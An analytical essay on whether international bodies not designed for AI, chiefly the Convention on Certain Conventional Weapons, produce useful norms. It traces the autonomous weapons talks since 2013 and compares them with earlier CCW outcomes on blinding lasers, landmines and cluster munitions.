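# Do mismatched diplomatic forums build useful norms for AI?

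## What a mismatched forum is, and how to tell whether it produced a norm

Much of the international diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in bodies that governments set up for other purposes. States discuss AI ethics at the UN's education and culture agency, AI standards at its telecommunications agency and, in meetings under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms, weapons that choose their own targets. Such a body is a mismatched forum, meaning that its mandate, members, decision rule, expertise or powers only partly fit the issue. Some diplomats, campaigners and scholars expect these talks to produce rules and terms that other bodies then use, while others think they take up time and attention that a better-suited process would need.

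Autonomous weapons are the best-known example. Once activated, these weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, raised the subject at the Human Rights Council in May 2013. Six months later it had reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief at the time, recalled in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that she had pressed governments to move Heyns's work from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries then backed action under the CCW.

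Two features made the convention attractive. Its parties can add protocols, so one on autonomous weapons was at least possible. They also decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a mandate or a decision, whereas the General Assembly votes by majority. Kane thought the consensus rule had clearly mattered to governments. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), cited the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a pre-emptive ban, as a reason to use the convention. The forum therefore suited both people who wanted a treaty and governments that wanted to be able to prevent one.

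In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May. A mandate is the subject matter and powers that states have given a body, in its founding treaty or a later decision. This one allowed only discussion. Gandenberger (2013) reported in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* that India proposed tying the discussion to the convention's aims, and the other parties accepted. Austria and Brazil put on record that the talks should not stop other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting within their own mandates. So governments were already arguing in 2013 about how far a weapons treaty should define the issue.

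### Five parts of fit

Fit has five parts, and a body can do well on one and badly on the next.

| Part of fit | What to ask | Autonomous weapons in the CCW |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Does the mandate cover the whole issue? | It covers weapons in armed conflict. Police use in peacetime falls outside. |
| Members | Do the states whose conduct matters most take part? | The United States, Russia, China and Israel do. The convention had 125 parties in 2015, so some 70 UN members were outside it. |
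| Decision rule | How many states can stop a decision? | One. |
| Expertise | Do the people in the room understand the subject? | Disarmament diplomats do the talking. Few AI specialists came to the April 2018 session. |
| Powers | What can the body do with an agreement? | Its parties can add a binding protocol, but they have no inspectors to check compliance. |

The parts depend on one another. The CCW does well on members partly because governments with large weapons programmes join knowing that, under its decision rule, nobody can outvote them. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) call the general problem the dilemma of breadth and depth: an agreement rarely has both many members and strict rules. Their example is the Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators gave up most legal obligations so that the United States could join without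 a Senate vote. The United States later left for a time anyway. A body designed for AI from the start would face the same choice, so one can't infer much about a forum's results from a mismatch on paper without comparing it with the fit that was actually available.

### Texts, norms and the consensus rule

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or firms should behave, whether or not it is law. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the usual starting point in political science, stresses the "ought" in a norm: people recognise it because breaking it draws disapproval. Legally binding instruments are treaties or protocols that create obligations for the states that join them. Soft law covers agreed texts that are not legally binding, such as recommendations, principles and resolutions. A norm can rest on either kind of text or on none at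 all. A treaty that its parties ignore is still law, but very little shared expectation supports it.

Under a consensus rule, states adopt a decision only if no participating state formally objects. This requires less than unanimous approval, since a government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass. Political scientist Charli Carpenter writes in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* that governments that want to keep a weapon can veto or stall, so the result tends towards the least that everyone will accept. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, protects civilian areas from firebombing but still allows incendiary attacks on soldiers. The advantage of the rule is that a consensus text has at least the acquiescence of the states with the most weapons, which a majority vote cannot guarantee.

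Finnemore and Sikkink describe the growth of a norm as a life cycle with three stages. In the first, emergence, committed individuals and groups, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first set of governments. Once a critical mass has adopted the norm, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt it to look legitimate, to conform or to be well thought of. Finally the norm becomes habit, and people stop debating it. Many norms never reach the second stage, and those that do rarely reach it before about a third of all states have adopted them. For example, twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, introduced votes for women in the eighty-odd years to 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt a norm early, because some norms achieve nothing unless the countries that engage in the conduct at issue adopt them.

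This kind of counting is unreliable when governments adopt a text by consensus. A hundred of them can let it through at once, and so pass the one-third mark, without any of them having changed its mind.

The life cycle also explains why the choice of forum matters. Norm entrepreneurs need a platform, often a standing organisation with other purposes, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that those purposes can shape the content of the norm. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. On that reasoning, a weapons convention will tend to produce rules about weapons, even if the talks began out of concern for the right to life.

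### What a partly fitting forum can add

Negotiators need a name for a thing before they can agree on a rule about it, and supplying that name is perhaps the easiest contribution a mismatched forum can make. Finnemore and Sikkink note that, in another field, opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision". Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* recounts that the NGO proposed, at the opening session of the weapons talks in May 2014, that delegates concentrate on "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Delegations from 87 countries were there. Two years later speakers were using the phrase throughout the meeting, according to Kane, although the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The governments had settled on the subject of the argument, though not on a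 term for it.

Talks also bring the same specialists together year after year. Haas (1992) explains how such people come to influence policy. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised competence who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy project. Governments turn to these experts when they are uncertain. The experts then describe the problem, suggest where a country's interests lie and pick out points for negotiation. If they obtain posts in ministries and secretariats, their influence can last. There was much uncertainty when the autonomous weapons talks began in 2014, since few of the governments present had a national policy.

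Haas's definition is demanding, though. A military lawyer, a roboticist and a campaigner who meet in Geneva every spring may share none of the four things it requires. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked too narrowly at groups of scientists. Without that restriction, a group of diplomats or military lawyers might count as an epistemic community. Haas also held that the distribution of power among states limits what experts can achieve, which is especially relevant to weapons. One study in the same journal issue as Haas's article, on the economists who worked on the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters outside the political fight.

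Governments that attend a forum eventually have to say something, and others can then hold them to it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 67 countries that, since 2013, had set out views on autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum for the first time. The CCW did not prompt all of these statements, because 44 of the 67 countries first spoke in 2013, before its first expert meeting, and almost two dozen countries took part in that year's debate at the Human Rights Council.

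Finally, a forum can produce spillover, which is the use elsewhere of a rule, term or practice worked out inside it. (Scholars of European integration once used the word more ambitiously, for the hope that joint technical work would change the attitudes of those who did it.) The CCW's parties adopted a set of guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. France and Germany, which had asked the CCW for a political declaration two years earlier, then presented the same principles as "a political declaration" under the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of states, as Article 36 (2019) recorded with some displeasure.

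### How the same talks can do damage

Forum shopping means choosing the body most likely to give the outcome one wants, and a government may want no outcome at all. Cihon and colleagues note that a government under pressure at home can satisfy its critics by moving a question to a forum with little power and pointing to the talks as evidence that it is acting. Powerful states have had the most success with forum shopping. When developing countries tried to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer states pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

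Weaker states can also use mismatched forums to their advantage. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) analyses regime shifting, in which states and NGOs move lawmaking to institutions that suit them better. Developing countries that disliked the WTO's agreement on intellectual property took their case to bodies for biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, and in some of these they obtained new treaties and declarations. Much of the appeal of those bodies was that their subject matter fit patent law poorly. Choosing a mismatched forum is therefore not necessarily an attempt to obstruct.

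Trimming is a less obvious harm. Delegates drop the parts of a problem that lie outside the mandate, and people come to treat the remainder as the whole problem. India's 2013 wording tied the discussion to the purposes of a convention on the conduct of war, which left little room for Heyns's concern with killing outside war. Negotiators sometimes trim in advance. Cihon and colleagues describe how the drafters of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the WTO, although nobody had ordered them to.

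Each additional forum is a burden on small delegations. Kane pointed out that some states have no mission in Geneva, and that many missions consist of an ambassador and a few staff, who often lack the legal and scientific background to argue with the large delegations. NGOs are also burdened, because they have to cover meetings on several continents, while a great power can send someone to each one. This burden comes from the number of forums and would exist even if all of them suited AI perfectly, but adding AI to the agendas of existing bodies increases the number of forums that discuss it.

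The last danger is that the weakest text everyone could accept becomes the most that governments will agree to later. A government that faces demands for more can reply that it already supports the agreed principles, and negotiators elsewhere may start from the same words because no one will object to them. Reusing text in this way is useful if later negotiators build on it rather than stop there. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had this danger in mind in August 2026 when it urged states to see the CCW's draft on autonomous weapons "strengthened, not cut down or weakened".

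### One body among many

No forum on AI works alone, so its effects depend on what the others are doing. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, introduced the standard term for this situation, a "regime complex", which is a set of partly overlapping institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, where five separate sets of international rules applied at once.

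"The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources" makes four predictions about regime complexes. Existing rules would constrain new ones, parties would shop for the forum that favoured them, and legal inconsistencies would appear where the sets of rules meet. Finally, because nobody can negotiate everything at once, diplomats would write broad language and leave the working solutions to those who carry it out. The formal rules would then follow whatever had worked. If this last prediction holds, vague wording in an early text is poor evidence of failure, and one has to look at what officials did with it.

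Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI would be better off with a single central institution. Such a body could carry more political weight, avoid duplicated effort and make it easier to take part, but it could also be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They worried most about a central body that survives without being effective, because it could block better efforts. Purpose-built forums can therefore displace better ones too. They concluded that a badly designed central institution might be worse than fragmentation, and that researchers should meanwhile watch whether the scattered bodies were beginning to organise themselves.

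Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom*, argued that the effect of overlap depends on whether institutions do different jobs. Where they are substitutes for one another, forum shopping generally reduces how far states change their policies. A 2025 study of more than a hundred AI governance institutions, summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), found only weak differentiation by function. Together, these findings suggest that forum shopping does harm in AI governance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) includes the more hopeful view that a distributed network of bodies may cope better with a fast-moving technology than a single point of control.

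Two further objections concern the theory itself. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the picture of overlapping institutions suits commercial AI reasonably well but breaks down for the most powerful future systems, where rival states are building opposed security arrangements and have no common problem to divide up. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) makes a related objection in its review of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper. It argues that choosing the right institution settles little until one knows who has the capacity and incentive to make, enforce and adapt rules.

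### Four levels of evidence

Whether a forum has produced a norm is a question of evidence, and the evidence comes at four levels:

1. States adopt a text in the forum.
2. Another forum reuses the text, or a term or practice from it.
3. Governments write it into national law, military doctrine or administrative rules.
4. States or firms change what they do.

Adoption of a text is weak evidence that a forum produced a norm, especially under consensus, where it may mean only that nobody cared enough to object. The wording also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms are more effective than ambiguous ones, and clear wording makes it possible to tell later who broke the norm.

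Reuse is stronger evidence when the second forum has different members or a different staff. If the same few governments carry their own paragraph from one meeting to the next, as France and Germany did in 2019, they have repeated it without persuading anyone new. Two bodies may also use the same words because both took them from an older source, such as international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Cihon and colleagues proposed studying such links with surveys of practitioners, maps of which institutions cite which, and automated comparison of their texts. For a single case, citations and dates provide most of the evidence.

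When a country's law or doctrine matches a forum's text, the forum may not have produced the norm. A ministry may have adopted the rule because of the talks, or it may have had the rule for years and sent its diplomats to write it into the international text. The order of events usually shows which happened.

Conduct is the hardest to interpret. A state may refrain from building a weapon because the weapon does not work or costs too much, rather than because of a norm. A norm can also exist without changing conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate the two, citing the American explanations for keeping landmines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against the mines. A government's excuses are therefore good evidence that a norm exists, even when that government is breaking it. The four levels also need not come in order. Women's suffrage spread in much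 the same way in Latin America, which had a regional body for women's issues from 1928, as in parts of the world that had none.

### Why displacement is hard to prove

Displacement means that talks in one forum delay, weaken or prevent a better-suited process elsewhere. Critics have long accused the CCW of this. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) called on governments to move the subject to another forum after nearly ten years of talks without tangible results. In the International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity*, Bonnie Docherty said that every year stuck in the current forum gave developers more time to perfect the weapons and make them commercially viable.

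Carpenter called the same decade a necessary step. On this account, campaigners never expected to persuade the states with a veto. They went to Geneva to find sympathetic governments, test their arguments, make friends among the diplomats, and give the CCW "a chance to fail", since a visible failure helps rally support for a treaty made elsewhere.

Both readings fit the record because they disagree about what would have happened without the talks. To show displacement, one needs a better-suited process that somebody was ready to start, and reason to think the existing talks stopped them. A long delay does not establish either. Earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW after a single failed round, while the campaign on autonomous weapons stayed for two. That could suggest displacement, but Carpenter offers other explanations: the pandemic, the lack of victims to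 point to, disagreements among campaigners over what exactly was wrong with the weapons, and the absence of a state willing to pay for and host a separate process. Even well-informed predictions about a move to another forum can be wrong. Carpenter was certain that the next meeting on a treaty would not be in Geneva, but the CCW group went on meeting there and adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument in September 2026.

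The behaviour of opponents is useful but limited evidence. Kane predicted that governments opposed to a treaty would resist any move to the General Assembly, because they would lose control of the issue there. If they fight to keep a subject in one forum, they evidently think the forum matters. This does not show that a treaty made without them would change what they do. Cihon and colleagues raise the possibility that the obstacle is geopolitical and would remain whichever institution took up the issue.

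Better evidence would be a government stating on record that it declined to support a rival process because talks were already under way, or a rival process that the same backers started soon after the first one collapsed. Comparison with issues that did leave the original forum is of limited help, because those issues tend to have a committed sponsor already, and that sponsor might have got results in the original forum too.

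## Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions: three earlier results from the weapons convention

The CCW's best result is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which campaigners held up as a model for autonomous weapons. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed rules on landmines so weak that most of the world's states signed a ban outside the convention the following year. A decade later the parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and a group of states again negotiated one elsewhere.

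### How the convention works

Governments adopted the convention, a short framework treaty with protocols attached, in October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The negotiators discussed many weapons but agreed on only three protocols in 1980, covering weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Later conferences added protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003. Each state chooses which protocols to accept but must accept at least two, and a new protocol needs acceptance by twenty states to enter into force.

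The parties meet every year and hold a longer review conference about every five years. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists the latest for 16–20 November 2026. Other states, international organisations and NGOs may attend as observers. Under the 1980 text, a conference met only if states asked for one, and France requested the first in February 1993. The regular timetable came later. The consensus rule came from the conferences' own procedure. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalled that before the first review conference it only "appeared likely" that the parties would require consensus for a new protocol.

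### Blinding lasers

Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes international humanitarian law, and took part in the laser negotiations. By her account, Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at the 1986 International Conference of the Red Cross, seeking a resolution that declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states opposed it, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

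The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. One examined in detail what lasers do to the eye, and another compared blindness with other battlefield injuries because some governments argued that a blinded soldier was better off than a dead one. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, could not agree whether existing law already banned the weapons, but most participants wanted a new CCW protocol.

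Governments called the review conference to deal with landmines, and most did not want a second subject to distract from that. Only persistent Swedish pressure kept the option of new protocols in the preparatory documents. The landmine campaign later helped, because the European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all added support for a laser ban to resolutions on mines. By January 1995, 25 countries backed a laser protocol and only the United States opposed it, which was enough to block it because decisions required consensus.

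The United States changed its position during 1995. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet advertised that the weapon could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Officials who had thought the problem was far off could now see that many armies would soon have such weapons. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, which prompted a high-level Pentagon review, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and backed negotiations. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) described this as the reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

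The chairman had set aside four half-days for the subject, and the delegates adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. Its first article follows Perry's wording closely. The French delegation took the phrase "specifically designed" to mean "exclusively" designed, which would have exempted any laser with a second use. The Americans said that one blinding function was enough to bring a weapon under the ban, and the ICRC persuaded the delegates to write that into the text. The second article requires states to take feasible precautions, including training, so that their other lasers do not blind people. The third exempts accidental blinding by legitimate lasers, including those used against optical equipment.

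Sweden and the ICRC had wanted a stronger agreement. The ICRC's draft would have banned blinding as a method of warfare with any weapon, but several countries refused. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification. Negotiators dropped an Austrian clause on compliance, mainly for lack of time.

Early conduct was nevertheless more restrained than the protocol required. On 5 October, while the conference was still in session, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle programme, although the exemption for lasers aimed at optics might have covered it. Norinco appeared to have taken its laser off the market, and Doswald-Beck knew of no other programmes in 1996. The protocol had its twentieth ratification by early 1998.

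This is evidence at the fourth and strongest level, conduct, but the forum deserves only part of the credit. The United States changed its policy before the negotiation began, and the treaty then adopted that policy. The conference gave the Pentagon a deadline for deciding its position, and gave governments a place to turn one country's decision into law for others. Armies also gave up little under the ban. They kept their laser range-finders and target designators, and accepted no inspections. The only blinding laser known to have reached service was a British naval device of the early 1980s, since discontinued. If a major army had already built its tactics around blinding lasers, the need for consensus would probably have protected them.

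### Landmines and cluster munitions: two bans made elsewhere

The 1995 conference met to settle the rules on landmines, but the talks broke down. Delegates resumed in Geneva and adopted an amended protocol on 3 May 1996. It banned anti-personnel mines that standard detectors cannot find, but not anti-personnel mines in general. It also required armies to fence, mark and monitor minefields unless the mines destroyed themselves. States could put off the main technical requirements for nine years, as China, Pakistan and Russia later did. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) attributes the modest result to the need for every state to agree, including those that used mines most.

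Both outside processes had a single government as sponsor, a short timetable and a conference that could decide by a two-thirds vote.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the CCW | Weak protocol, May 1996 | No mandate to negotiate a ban, November 2006 |
| First outside conference | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Text agreed | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
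| Signing | Ottawa, December 1997, by 122 states | Oslo, December 2008, by 94 states |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in 2026 | 162 | 112 |

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, started the first process. At the end of the October 1996 conference, which 50 states attended, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. The United States joined the final negotiations, did not get the exceptions it wanted, and did not sign.

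The Ottawa negotiators took their central definition from the CCW. Its 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. Campaigners feared that a producer could escape the ban by giving a mine a second purpose, so the negotiators dropped the word "primarily". A similar ambiguity had troubled the laser negotiators in 1995.

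People also moved from the Geneva talks to the separate process led by Canada. Governments that favoured a ban had begun meeting campaigners alongside the 1996 sessions, and Canada announced its conference as those sessions ended. Most of the evidence came from outside the talks, from surgeons, mine clearers and a March 1996 ICRC study that questioned the military value of mines.

The CCW took longer to reach a crisis over cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Its parties first dealt with the debris in the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which covers clean-up but does not restrict the weapons themselves. After Israel used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon in 2006, a group of states asked the CCW's review conference in November for a mandate to negotiate a treaty on them. The United States, Russia, China and India were among those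 opposed. Norway announced a separate process as the conference closed, and negotiators finished the new convention eighteen months later.

The preamble of the Convention on Cluster Munitions welcomes the CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war, and the convention's duties to destroy stocks and clear land follow the Ottawa treaty. Delegates in Geneva had argued for years over whether better fuses would solve the problem of unexploded bomblets, but field evidence did more to settle the argument. In Lebanon, investigators found that a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism had failed closer to one time in ten, though its makers rated it at about one failure in a hundred. Britain, which had used the same bomblet in Iraq, gave up its last cluster munitions during the Dublin conference.

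It is hard to argue that the CCW talks displaced other negotiations on landmines or cluster munitions. The CCW spent about three years on landmines, but nobody offered to host a rival negotiation until its protocol proved disappointing. On cluster munitions, Norway was ready to host one as soon as the 2006 CCW conference failed. If anything, the CCW talks brought the future sponsors together and showed them which states would never agree.

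The CCW's parties kept working on their own protocol on cluster munitions, and by the review conference of November 2011 they had a draft with strong American support. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States argued that states outside the 2008 convention held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks, and that a partial rule for those states was better than none. On the last day, fifty states, many of them parties to the 2008 convention, objected that the draft would give legal cover to weapons that convention had banned, and the talks collapsed.

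So the consensus rule also let supporters of a strict norm defend it against a weaker text, but this meant losing the weaker text's restrictions. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Russia has used old stocks of cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022, alongside newly developed models. The 1980 cut-off in the weaker text might have covered some of the old ones, though nobody can know whether Russia would have joined the protocol or kept to it.

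### Do the treaties bind anyone who matters?

Critics say that treaties made outside the CCW bind the states that needed them least. China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 31 states outside it. None of the 18 countries that still make cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, has joined the 2008 convention, according to Mines Action Canada.

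Defenders argue that a ban can shame states that never sign it, and for mines there is decent evidence of this. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Members did most of the destruction, but transfers would not have virtually ended if outsiders had kept trading freely. Global Rift reports that even the main holdouts largely avoided using mines for years.

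The record on cluster munitions is more mixed. Human Rights Watch (2026) found no confirmed use by any party to the treaty since governments adopted its text in 2008. In April 2025 it found little evidence of significant stocks in several European countries that were free to use the weapon, including Greece, Poland, Romania and Türkiye, and took this to suggest that the weapon was not a priority for those armies. In September 2026 it listed Poland and Romania among nine countries with evidence of production. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but it has since resumed production under a contract with the US defence department.

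Members have also begun to leave. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster munitions convention, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Humanity & Inclusion notes that the country was one of the first to sign. According to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns*, officials cited Russia's use of the weapon and the need for every available means of defence. Lithuania had no stocks, so leaving changed its legal obligations more than its military capability.

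The exits from the mine ban are more serious. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and all five had left by 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of mines. Ukraine, still a member, says it has suspended the treaty while it is at war, but the treaty does not allow suspension. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in the same period, but they do not make up for the loss of five countries on or near Russia's border.

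These departures weaken the norm but don't show that it was meaningless. The five governments gave formal notice and public reasons when they could have quietly stockpiled mines. Human Rights Watch recorded that at least 22 other members responded to the notices, and at least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention. These reactions suggest that the norm still has some force. But countries kept to it most easily when they did not expect to be invaded, and these governments abandoned it when that changed.

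Having the great powers inside the CCW has not worked much better. Russia has been a party since 2005 to the amended mines protocol, which limits where and how armies may lay mines, but it has still used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Since joining a consensus agreement did not prevent that, Russia's absence from the Ottawa treaty was probably a smaller loss than the treaty's critics suppose.

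Casualty figures do not settle the argument. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar, which never joined the mine ban, had the most casualties, but much of the increase came from Syria, where civilians were returning home after the war (Associated Press, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

### How far the precedents reach AI

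All three cases concern physical weapons, which the CCW was made to handle. They offer some guidance on autonomous weapons but very little on AI ethics or technical standards, where negotiators have no object to ban or stockpile to destroy. Even for autonomous weapons, the laser precedent fits less closely than campaigners have suggested. Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind, and an engineer knows whether a laser was designed for that. But autonomous targeting may be one software setting in a drone that also flies under human control, and an inspector could not see that setting from outside. The protocol's less famous second article, on precautions and training in the use of lawful lasers, is arguably the closer model.

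The Ottawa route also depended on many countries having mines. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, so the treaty removed tens of millions of mines even without the great powers. Advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China. If those two ignored a ban, its members would have far less to give up, though the ban could still bind the many armies that buy autonomous weapons from others.

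Evidence would also be harder to collect for autonomous weapons. Surgeons could photograph mine injuries, and clearance teams could count unexploded bomblets, but an investigator at the site of a drone strike may have no way to tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

These three subjects are the ones people remember. In 1994 Sweden also proposed a CCW protocol on naval mines, and Switzerland proposed one on small-calibre bullets. Delegates gave both very little attention, and no country took them up in another forum, as Canada did with landmines and Norway did with cluster munitions.

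## What the talks on autonomous weapons have agreed since 2014

By late 2026 the CCW's parties had spent twelve years on autonomous weapons, about four times as long as they spent on landmines. They still have no treaty, and their review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The main texts agreed so far are eleven guiding principles from 2019, the conclusions of a 2023 report, and the set of elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026.

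### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The parties held one informal meeting of experts a year from 2014 to 2016, at which academics, engineers and military lawyers gave presentations and diplomats responded. The meetings' only joint outcome was a recommendation to make the talks formal. The CCW's 2016 review conference did so by creating the GGE, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The group's name is a little misleading, since any party can take part and most speakers are diplomats.

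The GGE first met in November 2017, and the talks again opened with panels. Acheson (2017) wrote in *Losing control* that the speakers on military effects were more enthusiastic about the weapons than those on law and ethics, and that all the panels kept returning to terminology, starting with the word "autonomy".

In 2018 the group drew up ten possible guiding principles. It added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties adopted the list that November. Most of the principles restate duties that states already had. International humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. People stay responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States have to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and should guard against hacking, theft and the spread of the technology to terrorist groups. A few protect other interests. Policy should not hold back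 peaceful uses of autonomous technology, for instance, and the CCW is an appropriate place to discuss the subject.

Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with the law. This wording got around a dispute over human control. At that August's session, which ran until three in the morning, Russia and the United States objected to references to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Every delegation could accept "interaction" because it can mean a soldier aiming by hand or a technician pressing a start button.

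This was a small result for five years of meetings, but later drafters built on it. The draft elements of December 2025 include the principle on accountability almost word for word, along with its companion principle on a "responsible chain of human command and control". But this reuse took place within one forum, among many of the same people.

### Two tiers

The principles left open what states should forbid. The most widely supported answer is a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest. In May 2021 the ICRC proposed a version that other delegations have argued about ever since. It would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use.

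Governments that disliked the content of the two-tier proposals could still accept their structure of bans and limits. In 2023 the United States and six allies put forward draft articles with both, but their bans covered only what humanitarian law already forbids. China had suggested in 2022 that a weapon was unacceptable if it was lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by itself beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict the countries that joined the ban very little. The two-tier idea therefore became common ground before anyone had settled the main question of whether the bans in the first tier add anything to existing law.

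The GGE's 2023 report included a modest version of both tiers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, its conclusions rule out the use of systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. For other systems, states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train the people who use them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, the group devoted a substantial part of its work to legal reviews, in which a government checks a new weapon against its legal obligations before fielding it. The same piece, from an institute at the US military academy, criticises the ICRC for pushing new bans at the expense of its older role as guardian of the law as a whole.

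### Thirty days and a rolling text

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let delegations that wanted a treaty work on the same paragraphs as delegations that wanted nothing binding, but it also meant that nobody could be sure what kind of document they were drafting.

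Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, used a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes in its 2025 yearbook that the group could spend 2024 on substance because no report was due that year. The group met formally for ten days a year in two sessions, thirty days in all, and the chair held informal consultations in between. He presented the result a week after its adoption and credited the rolling text with moving delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical detail, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

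Every version of the draft opened with the warning that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole. The NGO Article 36 (2024) commented in detail on the July 2024 version and, in the same document, urged states to negotiate a treaty in a forum where no single government could block it. Doing both is a sensible hedge if the draft's wording might be useful elsewhere.

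### The five elements

The chair had arranged the draft in five "boxes" by the end of 2025, and the adopted set covers the same five subjects. The wording quoted here comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

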